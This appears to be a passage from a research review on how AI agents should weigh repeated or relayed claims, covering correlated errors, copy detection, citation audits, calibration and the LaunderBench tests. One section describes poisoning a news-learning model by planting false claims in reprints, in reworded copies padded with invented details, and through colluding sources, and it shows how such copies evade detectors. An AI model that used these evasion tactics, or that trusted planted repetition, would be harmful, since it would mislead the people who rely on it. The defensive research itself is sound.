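Later findings are less stark. *Source independence affects argument persuasiveness when the relevance is clear* found that people do respond to independence if they can see why it matters. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, 78 American adults each judged 60 real claims in imitation social-media posts. Most participants were about equally persuaded by independent and shared sources, but some gave more weight to the independent ones. An average over everyone would therefore hide a minority who do correct for shared sources. Enke and Zimmermann also found such a minority.

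People who try to correct for shared sources may still disagree about which sources are shared. Young, Madsen and De-Wit (2025), in *Belief polarization can be caused by disagreements over source independence*, argue that this can polarize people's beliefs without any biased reasoning. Someone who thinks ten articles come from one press release will barely change her mind further after reading the first. Her neighbour, who thinks they are ten separate investigations, may end up almost certain, even if the two agree on how reliable each article would be on its own.

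## How much do several reports add when they come from one source?

Several reports from one source are usually worth more than a single report, but less than the same number of independent ones. How much they are worth depends on how closely their errors are related. Suppose ten people each estimate how many hours the waterworks pump has been out of action. They are equally accurate, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation *r*. If *r* is 0, one person's error gives no hint of another's. If *r* is 1, they all make the same error. In general, *k* such reports are worth

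*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. The formula comes from comparing averages. The variance of an estimate is its average squared error, and averaging *n* independent estimates divides the variance by *n*. Averaging *k* correlated estimates divides it only by the number the formula gives, because the part of the error that everyone shares doesn't cancel out.

At *r* = 0.5, ten reports count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones, and a hundred count as 1.98. The formula approaches 1/*r* as *k* grows, so any number of reports with this correlation counts for less than two independent ones.

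| Correlation of errors | 2 reports | 10 reports | 100 reports | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Hooper's rule for concurrent witnesses assumes the case in the top row. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived general ceilings on how much dependent sources can add and called them "remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, agree that another correlated expert usually adds very little, but show that Clemen and Winkler's formula gives bizarre results as the errors approach perfect correlation. For example, if one expert's error were always exactly double another's, doubling the better estimate and subtracting the worse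 one would give the exact truth, though nobody should rely on errors being that regular.

### Copying a report and rereading a document

An agent rarely knows *r*, but it can often work out where the shared error comes from. Bara models a report's error as the sum of an error from the source and an error from the reader. If the readers err independently of each other, *r* is the source's share of the total variance.

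Suppose the waterworks keeps a logbook that is typically wrong by 10 hours about how long the pump has been out, and anyone who reads it typically adds another error of 10 hours. Half the variance then comes from the log, so *r* is 0.5. Variances add, so one reading has a typical error of √(100 + 100), or 14.1 hours. A verbatim copy of that reading repeats both errors, so averaging the two leaves the typical error at 14.1. If a second person reads the log and the agent averages the two people's readings, the typical error falls to 12.2, because the readers' mistakes partly cancel. Averaging ten people's readings brings it to 10.5, but no number of readings can bring it below 10, the error in the log itself. Averaging one reading from each of two independent logs would also bring it to 10.

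Bara calls the general version of this limit the no-minting principle. It applies the data-processing inequality to all the reports at once, so reports derived only from a given body of evidence cannot add to the information in it. A second reader can still find something the first one missed, so an agent that discards every report after the first may lose information.

The word "only" matters when the reader is a language model, because a model that paraphrases the log may correct an impossible date using something it learned in training. Its report then draws on a second source that wouldn't appear in a list of the documents it read.

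### The same two reports, two right answers

Suppose a pump has a 50% chance of having failed, and an agent receives two reports that it has. Each source is right 70% of the time. If the second report is a copy of the first, the agent's credence should be 70%. If the reports are independent, it should be 84.5%. Bara uses this case to prove that no rule can always give the right answer from the reports alone. The agent sees the same two sentences either way, so any rule must give the same credence in both cases. The best compromise, 77%, is wrong by about 7 points in each case.

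An agent that knows how common copying is can still be right on average. Suppose half of all second reports are copies. Copies always agree with the original, but independent reports of this quality agree only 58% of the time, so agreement raises the probability of copying from 50% to 63%. The right credence in the claim is then about 75%. That figure is well calibrated over many such pairs, but too high for every copied pair and too low for every independent one. To do better, the agent has to learn something about where the reports came from.

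### Thirty-two readings of one memo

Bara tested these ideas with more than 20,000 calls to a small language model. The model read short memos about invented companies, whose revenue it could not have learned in training, and estimated each company's quarterly revenue. A memo gave the revenue of one part of the company directly, another as a percentage of the first, and a third as growth since the previous quarter, so the model had to do some arithmetic. The total implied by each memo differed from the company's true revenue by a random amount.

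For each of 300 companies, Bara combined between 1 and 32 estimates from a single memo and calculated a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. With a naive method that treated the estimates as independent, the range contained the true revenue 94.0% of the time for one estimate, but 26.3% of the time for 32. The range had become much narrower, but the combined estimate was hardly any more accurate. People also often treat estimates as independent when they share a source.

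The naive range was unreliable because the reports shared a memo, not because there were many of them. When Bara combined 16 estimates from one memo, the naive range contained the truth 40% of the time. With 16 estimates from 16 memos, it contained the truth 92.7% of the time, as often as the range from a method that took the memos into account.

That method also performed poorly when all the estimates came from one memo, with coverage as low as 85%. It treated the model's errors as independent between readings, but the model tended to repeat its mistakes, with a correlation of 0.72 between readings. After Bara adjusted for this, coverage returned to 94–95%. He decided on the adjustment after seeing the simpler method fail, but estimated the correlation from a separate set of companies. By his figures, the repeated mistakes raise *r* from 0.33 to about 0.81, so even unlimited readings of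 a memo are worth about 1.2 independent reports instead of 3. These numbers come from one model that was unreliable at arithmetic, so they may not apply to other models or documents.

Using different models helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4 independent judges. Five small open models, each used with two different prompts, made ten judges with a correlation of 0.21, worth about 3.5 independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their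 correlation was 0.39, so they were worth 2.2 independent votes, and adding more models like them could not raise that above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they matched the majority of 100 human judges 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be wrong when they all agreed.

Given the same questions, these models tended to get the same ones wrong, even though none copied another. An agent that gives one newsletter to three models should therefore expect their answers to share the newsletter's errors and some errors that the models introduce themselves.

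The effective number measures how much a panel adds to one of its members, not how accurate the panel is. The majority vote of the three leading models was right on 93% of 400 test questions, against 60% for the ten weaker judges, with ties counted as wrong. Hossain and colleagues also warn that if a few judges share a weakness, the average correlation can fall even as the panel's majority decisions become less reliable.

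### Can an agent recognise a copy by its wording?

A simple defence is to group reports with similar wording and count each group once. Bara tried this on sets of four revenue estimates that came either from one memo or from four. Software then added explanations to them in similar or different wording. Changing the wording changed the average number of groups by 1.4, while going from one memo to four changed it by 0.04, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

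The test was deliberately artificial. The explanations came from fixed templates and contained nothing from the memos, so their wording could not have shown which estimates shared a source. The result shows that wording can mislead such a filter, but real copies often keep more of the original.

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) looked for copies among 200,000 English news articles published between 2017 and 2019. The detector split the first 2,000 characters of each article into overlapping runs of five words and linked articles from different outlets that shared at least 60% of these runs. It linked 18.9% of the articles to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the 200,000 articles were a sample of only about 28% of the full collection, and many of their copies would have been in the rest.

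Metales and colleagues then classified 150 of the linked pairs. In 52, both outlets carried the same news agency story, and in 40 they had the same owner. Another 22 were syndicated articles, eight reproduced the same press release, and one was a republished article. In the other 27, the detector had mistakenly matched login pages and other standard text. Removing such text eliminated most of these mistakes and left the overall figure at 18.9%.

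### What three reprints did to four judges

The same study tested whether language models treat reprints as confirmations. Four models judged 80 false claims about invented people, such as the claim that Ta Tasken was born in Lima. The models saw one or more one-sentence reports from invented outlets and had to answer "true" or "false". Without any report, they accepted at most 1% of the claims.

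| Judge | One report | Three identical reports | Three differently worded reports | Three identical reports, with a note that they are one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 (14 billion parameters) | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The two smaller models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, went from mostly rejecting a claim to mostly accepting it after three reprints. The increases for the Gemini models were not statistically significant, and Flash's acceptance rate had almost no room to rise. The effect does not come from forcing the models to choose, since it also appeared when they could answer "unsure". With that option, phi4 accepted 33% of the claims after one report and 96% after three copies, and Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 11% to 59%.

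More copies of a false claim did not always make models more likely to accept it. Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted fewer claims after ten copies than after three. The names of the outlets also affected acceptance. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%.

The note in the last column made no significant difference to the smaller models. Gemini 2.5 Pro overreacted to it and rejected every claim, including true ones, although it had accepted 64% of the false claims based on a single report. A model that understood the note as being about the number of sources would have treated the three copies like one report.

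The judges had no other way to tell true claims from false ones, and they accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates. The experiment therefore measures how much repetition affects what they accept, not how often they would believe false news in practice. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Why rewrites escape

Metales and colleagues tested which copies their detector could catch. They edited 200 articles the way newspapers edit agency stories, removing the agency's name and the first line and cutting the last 30% of the text. The detector linked 92% of these reprints to their originals. The researchers also asked phi4, Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite the same articles in different words, keeping every fact, name and number. The detector caught none of the 600 rewrites.

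Rewording an article removes nearly all the five-word runs it shares with the original, while cutting off the end leaves most of them intact. For example, "The pump at the waterworks failed on Monday" and "On Monday a waterworks pump stopped working" make the same claim but share no run of five words.

Journalists reword stories too. *Rewrite the News* (Kuntur, Smirnova and colleagues, 2026) compared English articles by the Slovenian Press Agency with reports it had received from 15 foreign agencies in seven languages. The Slovenian agency mostly paraphrased and merged the foreign material. Fewer than one in twenty of the matches the study's software found paired a single sentence with just one other. The software looked for similar meaning in articles published on the same day, so some matches may be separate accounts of one event, but a search for identical wording would have missed most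 of the reuse.

Metales and colleagues therefore tried a different clue. A rewrite usually keeps the names, dates and figures of the original, while a reporter who investigates the same event independently tends to add new ones, such as the name of another witness. They measure what share of the names, dates, figures and quotations in a later article is missing from the earlier one, and treat the later article as a copy if that share is below 40%.

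The test caught 91% of phi4's rewrites, 90% of Flash's and 81% of Llama's. It wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of articles that two of the researchers had both judged to be independent reports of the same event. It scored a random rewrite as more copy-like than a random independent report 98 to 99% of the time. An older method that compares articles by their rarer words did about as well on that measure.

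But the test caught only 74% of rewrites when phi4 also invented a few names and details to make them look original. It flagged only 17% of articles that journalists had written from a shared source, such as a wire story or a press release. Journalists usually add names and figures of their own, which makes an article look independent even if its central claim still comes from the shared source. The test also cannot distinguish "the minister confirmed" from "the minister denied", because it compares only names and figures.

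### Showing the judge one report from each group

Metales and colleagues then used the detectors to protect a model that keeps learning from the news and trains only on claims that a judge accepts. They inserted invented claims into 15,084 real articles, grouped the articles that looked like copies, and showed the judge only the earliest report from each group. (The paper calls such a group a "chain", although its members may all have copied one original directly.)

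| Share of claims accepted | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per group | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |
| False claims in reprints | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| False claims in rewrites | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| False claims in rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| False claims from two colluding sources | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |

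These are large gains for a method that leaves the judge unchanged. The figures for reprints are partly circular, because the researchers had used the same detector to find the reprinted articles, but this does not affect the figures for rewrites. The test was also somewhat artificial, because the judge read the inserted sentence and the outlet's name instead of the whole article.

The loss of true claims is small for phi4 and substantial for Llama 3.2, which gives more weight to repetition. Llama 3.2 had accepted some true claims only because they appeared several times, so it stopped accepting them when the copies were removed. Grouping the reports does not fix a judge that accepts only a quarter of true claims.

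An earlier simulation with all four judges produced smaller gains. Showing one report per group reduced the judges' acceptance of copied false claims by 10 to 24 percentage points, and of true claims by at most 4.2 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained least because it usually accepted a claim after a single report.

The simulation also shows that even a low miss rate can defeat a detector. If each of ten reprints independently has an 8% chance of being missed, there is a 57% chance that at least one is, and the judge then sees what looks like a second source. Anyone spreading a false claim can raise that chance by publishing more copies. In the tests on actual rewrites, the misses were concentrated in a few articles. The detectors missed at least one copy in 15% of the sets of ten plain rewrites, compared with the 46% expected if misses at the same rate were independent. It is unknown whether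 other rewriting models would produce the same pattern.

### Shared mistakes

Teachers who suspect copying in an exam look for identical wrong answers. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) applied the same idea to databases. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so two careful sources that don't copy will often agree on the right answer but seldom make the same mistake.

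In the settings that Dong and colleagues used for their main test, each source is wrong 20% of the time, there are 100 possible wrong answers, and a copier takes 80% of its entries from the other source. Two independent sources give the same right answer 64% of the time, and a source and its copier do so 77% of the time, so a shared right answer has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2 in favour of copying. Independent sources give the same wrong answer 0.04% of the time, compared with 16% for a source and its copier, so the likelihood ratio for a shared wrong answer is about 400.

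An agent needs to know which answers are wrong to find the copiers, but working that out depends on knowing who copied. Dong and colleagues alternate between the two problems until the answers stop changing. In their example, five sources list the employers of five researchers. Only one source is right throughout, and two others copy from a third that makes mistakes. A majority vote gets three of the five researchers wrong. The method first calculates an 87% probability of copying between the accurate source and another good one, because they agree so often. The probability falls to 18% once the method identifies that they agree only on true answers. It finally gets four of the employers right, or all five if it also estimates how accurate each source is.

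They tested the method on the author lists that 877 online bookshops gave for computer science books, and checked the results against the covers of 100 of the books. A majority vote was right for 71% of these. Allowing for copying between shops raised this to 83%. Allowing for each shop's accuracy and for near-identical names as well raised it to 89%.

The method needs many entries from each source, so it would help little with two isolated reports about a pump. But the principle applies even to a single striking detail. If two newsletters give the pump the same wrong serial number, probably either one copied the other or both copied the same document.

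### Sources that agree to lie

Dong and colleagues also simulated falsifiers trying to change one answer in a database with 25 honest sources. Falsifiers who copied all their other entries from one another were easy to spot, and even a thousand of them failed. But when they copied only about half of those entries and filled in the rest at random, they looked independent, and six of them were enough to change the answer.

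Falsifiers who do not copy at all are even harder to detect. Suppose two repair firms agree to tell the waterworks that its pump needs replacing, and each writes its own report with its own measurements and recommendations. Nothing that Metales and colleagues measured in the text distinguished this kind of collusion from genuine confirmation. Their detectors merged only 1.0% of colluding pairs, about the same as the 1.2% of honest independent reports that they merged by mistake.

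A record of lineage might not help. Bara points out that such a record can show that one report came from another, but cannot prove that two reports have no common cause outside the record. Sources that gain from looking independent also have a reason to falsify the record. To uncover the repair firms' agreement, an agent would need evidence from outside their reports, such as a common owner or an inspection by someone the firms could not influence.

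## What do citation and confidence tests of search-using models leave out?

When a model answers a question and cites web pages, a tester can compare each sentence with the page it cites. This checks only the last step, from the page to the answer. It does not reveal whether the page is the fourth retelling of a guess or one of ten copies of a press release. Other tests compare a model's confidence with how often it is right. These could detect overconfidence in badly sourced claims, but only if they include enough such claims and the testers know which of them are true.

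### Does the source support the sentence?

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) counts a sentence as attributable to a source if a reader would accept it with "According to" and the source's name in front. If an encyclopedia gives George Harrison's date of birth and the month his first solo album came out, the sentence "Harrison was 25 when the album was released" passes, although the reader has to subtract to check it. The paper leaves the quality of the source to other tests, so a sentence can pass even if its only source is an anonymous forum post.

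Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated this kind of test in a benchmark called ALCE. Citation recall is the share of sentences that are fully supported by the passages they cite, taken together. Citation precision is the share of citations that are attached to a fully supported sentence and are not irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if its passage cannot support the sentence alone and the other cited passages can support it without that passage. A language model trained to recognise when one text implies another makes these judgements.

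Suppose a newsletter reports that the waterworks pump failed in March 2026, an inventory shows that it was installed in March 2006, and a brochure says that the waterworks supplies 40,000 homes. A model writes three sentences:

| Sentence | Documents cited | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pump failed in March 2026. | Newsletter, brochure | Yes | Newsletter |
| It failed 20 years after its installation. | Newsletter, inventory | Yes | Both |
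| The failure cut off 40,000 homes. | Brochure | No | None |

Recall is 2/3 (67%) and precision is 3/5 (60%). Gao and colleagues chose not to penalise redundant citations because human writers often cite several sources for an important claim, and readers may welcome the extra citations.

### Audits of citations in 2025 and 2026

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave 130 research questions to 14 models that searched the web and wrote cited reports. Their software fetched each cited page, and a judge model checked whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. They call the second measure factual accuracy, but it measures only whether the claim agrees with the page, so a false claim passes if the page makes the same mistake.

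| Model | Links that work | Pages on topic | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Citations got worse as the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150. The share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, though nearly all the links still led to relevant pages. The accuracy of the answers may fall less. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that the newer GPT-5.6-sol answered 82.9% of questions correctly from clean evidence and 78.9% when the evidence was buried.

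Part of the low support may come from the scoring. Onweller and colleagues apply a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, though the citation may have been for only some of them. The relevance judge also received at most 5,000 characters of each page. If the support judge had the same limit, it would have missed any evidence further down.

Other audits give quite different figures. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 303 questions to public systems in August 2025 and found that the cited source supported the statement for 79% of citations from GPT-5's deep-research mode, 58% from Perplexity's, and 31% from GPT-5 with ordinary web search. Their judge model's verdicts correlated with those of human annotators at only 0.62. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes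 results from another benchmark that range from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. An agent therefore can't use one of these percentages to set the error rate for the last hand a claim passed through without checking what the testers counted as support.

A model can also score low without making things up. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined an open-source research system in which one agent assembles the final report. Only about 31% of that agent's errors were claims its material did not support, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations.

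*OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked 4,649 citations to real papers that three models (GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4) gave when answering unsolved biomedical research questions. The cited paper supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, partly supported it in 46.7%, and was the wrong paper in 15.9%. When a second model judged the citations, the share of wrong papers was 10.6%. Baethge and Jergas estimated that 8.0% of quotations in medical papers have no support in their source, so the models did somewhat worse than human authors, but good sources may be harder to find for unsolved questions.

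In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters rated 2,709 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news in May and June 2025. Of these answers, 45% had a significant problem, and 31% had one with sourcing, the most common kind. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 15 to 24% for the other three. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) was still quoting the overall figures in July 2026, but they describe the products as they were a year earlier.

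### Did the model use the page it cites?

A page can support a model's sentence even if the model did not use the page to write it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that states from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cites a document containing the same fact. The citation is correct because the document supports the sentence, but it is not faithful because the answer did not depend on the document.

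Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, looked for unfaithful citations by planting words in source text. They gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, five passages and asked who played the Joker in a Batman film. It correctly answered Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then added four words from the model's answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still there.

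On two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, about one citation in seven moved to the passage with the planted words. The share was 9.1% on a third Wikipedia set and 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Three search agents, trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers, did no better overall. A citation that doesn't move may also be unfaithful, since a model that answers from memory can keep citing whichever passage fits best. These results come from small models, so rates for current commercial systems could be quite different.

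An unfaithful citation can lead a reader to discount a claim by the wrong amount. If a model took its explanation of the pump failure from a forum but cites the manufacturer's manual, a reader who checks the manual's history won't learn how many hands the explanation passed through before it reached the model.

### Measuring confidence

Testers often measure calibration with the Brier score and the expected calibration error. Lower is better for both. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. To find the expected calibration error, testers group answers by stated confidence, take the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.

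Suppose an agent judges ten claims, five of which are true:

| Stated confidence | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| 80% for every claim | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 50% for every claim | 0.25 | 0 |
| 90% for the true claims, 10% for the false ones | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The top row shows the agent that counted a copied newsletter as a second independent source and gave 80% confidence to claims that were true half the time. The agent in the middle row has a calibration error of zero but cannot tell true claims from false ones. The agent in the bottom row can tell them apart and has the best Brier score.

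Both scores are averages, so they can hide a serious problem with relayed claims. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in each of 1,000 answers and 900 are right. Its calibration error is zero. But if 100 of the answers rest on copied guesses and only 50 of those are right, the model is overconfident by 40 points on those 100 and slightly underconfident on the rest. To find this, a tester has to score the two groups separately, which requires knowing where the claims came from.

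#### What a model means by "probably"

Most answers express confidence in words, if at all. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared four measures of confidence on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. A model's internal probabilities for the possible answers were the best calibrated, followed by how often it repeated an answer when asked again. Hedging words came third, and the percentages it stated came last.

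A model might use "probably" differently from people but consistently, in which case a reader could learn what it means by the word. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models for this consistency on 11 sets of questions. They asked each question repeatedly and measured a model's confidence in a sentence by how rarely the model's other answers contradicted that sentence. They averaged this confidence over all the sentences containing a hedge to find what the hedge meant for that model.

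For GPT-5, these averages missed the model's confidence by 11 points on new questions of the same kind and by 26 points on other tasks. The errors were smaller for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 8 and 12 points, but its confidence hardly differed from one hedge to another. For most models, the order of hedges by confidence was similar across tasks, but for several this was largely because they were most confident when they didn't hedge at all. When Liu and Cohan counted only hedged sentences, the correlation between the rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. A reader can learn much less from such a model's choice between "possibly" and "probably" than from whether it hedges at all.

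A model with the right numbers may still choose the wrong words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, on describing simulated forecasts with phrases from a list. The models mostly made the same choice each time, but their phrases did not reliably follow the order of the numbers. They were worse at describing how certain a forecast was than how likely the event was. An agent passing on a claim needs to convey both, because a 50% chance based on long records is firmer than a 50% chance based on nothing.

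#### When the documents are wrong

Agreement between repeated answers is weak evidence that they are true if a model reads the same false page each time. The model may give the same wrong date in every answer, so the word "certainly" would match its measured confidence and still mislead the reader. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues cite a 2024 test, ClashEval, in which models adopted wrong retrieved text over their own correct knowledge more than 60% of the time. When pages conflict, repeated answers may vary, and measured confidence would then fall even if one page has a far better source than the others.

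The EBU's reviewers complained that assistants rarely admit when nobody knows the answer. The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions. One reviewer wrote that Gemini filled a gap with explanation where a good journalist would have described the limits of what is known.

### Five citations and one guess

Suppose somebody on a forum guesses that a worn bearing caused a pump failure, and five websites repeat the guess as fact. A model finds the five pages, writes "The pump failed because of a worn bearing", and cites them all. If the model's credence in this explanation was 20% beforehand and the guess has a likelihood ratio of 2, the odds should rise from 1:4 to 1:2, a credence of 33%. The five copies should add nothing.

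Now suppose that the five pages instead report five independent inspections, each also with a likelihood ratio of 2. The odds should rise to 8 to 1, a credence of 89%. The citation scores are the same in both cases:

| Measure | Five copies of one guess | Five independent inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Citation recall | 100% | 100% |
| Citation precision | 100% | 100% |
| Working links to relevant pages | 100% | 100% |
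| Source necessity | 20% | 20% |
| Credence the evidence justifies | 33% | 89% |

When each of five cited pages supports a sentence by itself, ALCE counts none of the citations as irrelevant. Gao and colleagues allowed at most three citations per sentence, but three copies would also score perfectly. Source necessity, one of the measures in *DeepTRACE*, is the share of listed sources that an answer needs to support all its supported statements. It shows that one page would be enough. But a developer who improved this score by dropping the other four pages would remove useless copies if the pages all repeated one source, and real evidence if they were independent.

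A calibration test could reveal the mistake if it included many such claims. A model that assigned 89% confidence to claims that were true a third of the time would have a Brier score of 0.53, compared with 0.22 if it assigned 33%. LaunderBench includes such cases by design, but ordinary question sets may have few.

A person who follows the links may also notice that a cited source is repeating a claim from elsewhere. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini attributed one claim to a Wikipedia page, which attributed it to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled *Le Monde* article. The EBU's report criticises this chain of sources as a dead end. But on sourcing, reviewers only had to judge whether the assistant's source supported its claims, so they didn't have to trace those claims further back.

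### Which tests notice a lost caveat?

Suppose the engineer writes, "The pump has probably failed. I have not checked the power supply." If a model cites her note to support "The pump has failed", a strict test of support should reject the sentence, because she wrote only that the pump had probably failed. *OpenBioRQ* could record it as partial support. Onweller and colleagues' judge accepts claims that are "supported or consistent", so it might accept this one.

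If the model writes "The pump has probably failed" and leaves out the power supply, the note still fully supports the sentence. Recall and precision are both perfect, because these scores cover only what an answer includes. The EBU's journalists might mark the answer down, since they also rated whether each answer gave enough context. They found significant problems with context in 14% of answers.

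If the newsletter has already dropped both caveats and the model cites the newsletter, the answer will pass every comparison with its source. A reviewer who rates context would notice the loss only if they knew about the engineer's note from somewhere else. Hirsch and colleagues compare each agent's output with its own input, so they can find caveats lost between agents, but not those lost before the system read its first page. A calibration test would detect the loss only if it led to wrong answers, for example if the power supply turned out to be the cause in many of the test cases.

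## Do current models give relayed claims less weight?

In most experiments published in 2026, researchers wrote the claims and sources themselves, because that is the easiest way to know a claim's full history. Some of the stronger models don't count copies of one source as separate evidence, at least when the copying is easy to see, but many others do. Hardly anyone has measured whether a model's confidence in a claim falls as the claim passes through more hands.

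### Who saw it, and who only heard?

The first part of LaunderBench tests whether a model can tell hearsay from testimony. Jiao and colleagues describe a chain in which a witness tells a second person what happened, the second person tells a third, and so on for up to six steps. The model has to say how each person knows what happened. The right answer is observation for the witness, testimony for the second person and hearsay for everyone after that.

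Each chain comes in two forms. One is a set of shuffled sentences, from which the model must work out who told whom, and the other is a list that states every link. Each form contains 60 cases of hearsay. The important mistake is calling hearsay testimony, because that treats the claim as closer to a witness than it is.

| Model | Hearsay called testimony, shuffled sentences | Hearsay called testimony, links listed |
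|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 44 | 41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 20 | 49 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-30B | 0 | 0 |

The two Qwen models made the opposite mistake and called all the testimony hearsay. The four models above them in the table made no mistakes.

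Listing the links helped GPT-4.1 and Haiku, as expected, but GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o did worse, so a model can evidently misread a chain even when it is shown every link. GPT-4o had made no errors with the shuffled sentences. With the links listed, it recognised 65% of the hearsay two steps from the witness, and that share fell with each further step, to 56%, 42%, 38% and finally 25% at six steps, though the last figure rests on only four cases.

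A harder version used more natural prose and added a rival chain pointing to a different culprit. Sonnet, Opus and o3 still never mistook hearsay for testimony, but GPT-4.1 did so with 33% of the hearsay, Haiku with 38% and GPT-4.1-mini with 55%.

The wording of the question matters too. An early version of the test defined "told" as having heard the news from a specific named person, which is true of nearly everyone in a chain. The models followed this definition, so they seemed unable to recognise hearsay. The problem disappeared when the researchers corrected the definition.

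These tests ask only for labels. A model that labels a claim hearsay may still believe it completely.

### A hobbyist's guess about a bronze

The second part of LaunderBench looks at ordinary answers. In one scenario, a user asks for the melting point of Karneth bronze, an invented alloy, and asks how well established the figure is. The model sees five pages, each marked with the pages it cites. Four confidently give 924 °C and cite the fifth, a blog by a hobbyist who melts scrap metal in a garage. The hobbyist never got a clean thermometer reading and admits that the figure is a hunch. GPT-4o-mini answered that the figure was "widely documented across multiple sources".

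Jiao and colleagues wrote 100 such scenarios in 20 subject areas. For 96 of them, they also made a control in which at least two independent primary records support the same claim. For the bronze, these are a laboratory report and a certified registry entry. The controls identify models that avoid the mistake only by doubting everything. A judge model decided whether each answer presented the claim as established. On a sample of 72 answers, the majority of five human readers agreed with all its decisions.

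| Model | Called established, one weak origin | Called established, independent records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B | 53% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 100% |
| o3 | 5% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 92% |
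| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 79% |

GPT-4o-mini treated the two kinds of evidence almost alike, while the five models with the lowest error rates nearly always told them apart. Among the six models with the highest error rates, 79% of the answers that called a weak claim established cited agreement between several sources as a reason, so they counted the same evidence more than once.

When one of the pages carried an editor's note that the figure was unverified and came from a single unsupported source, none of the twelve models described more than 4% of the claims as established. The models could follow this explicit warning, but they had trouble reaching the same conclusion on their own.

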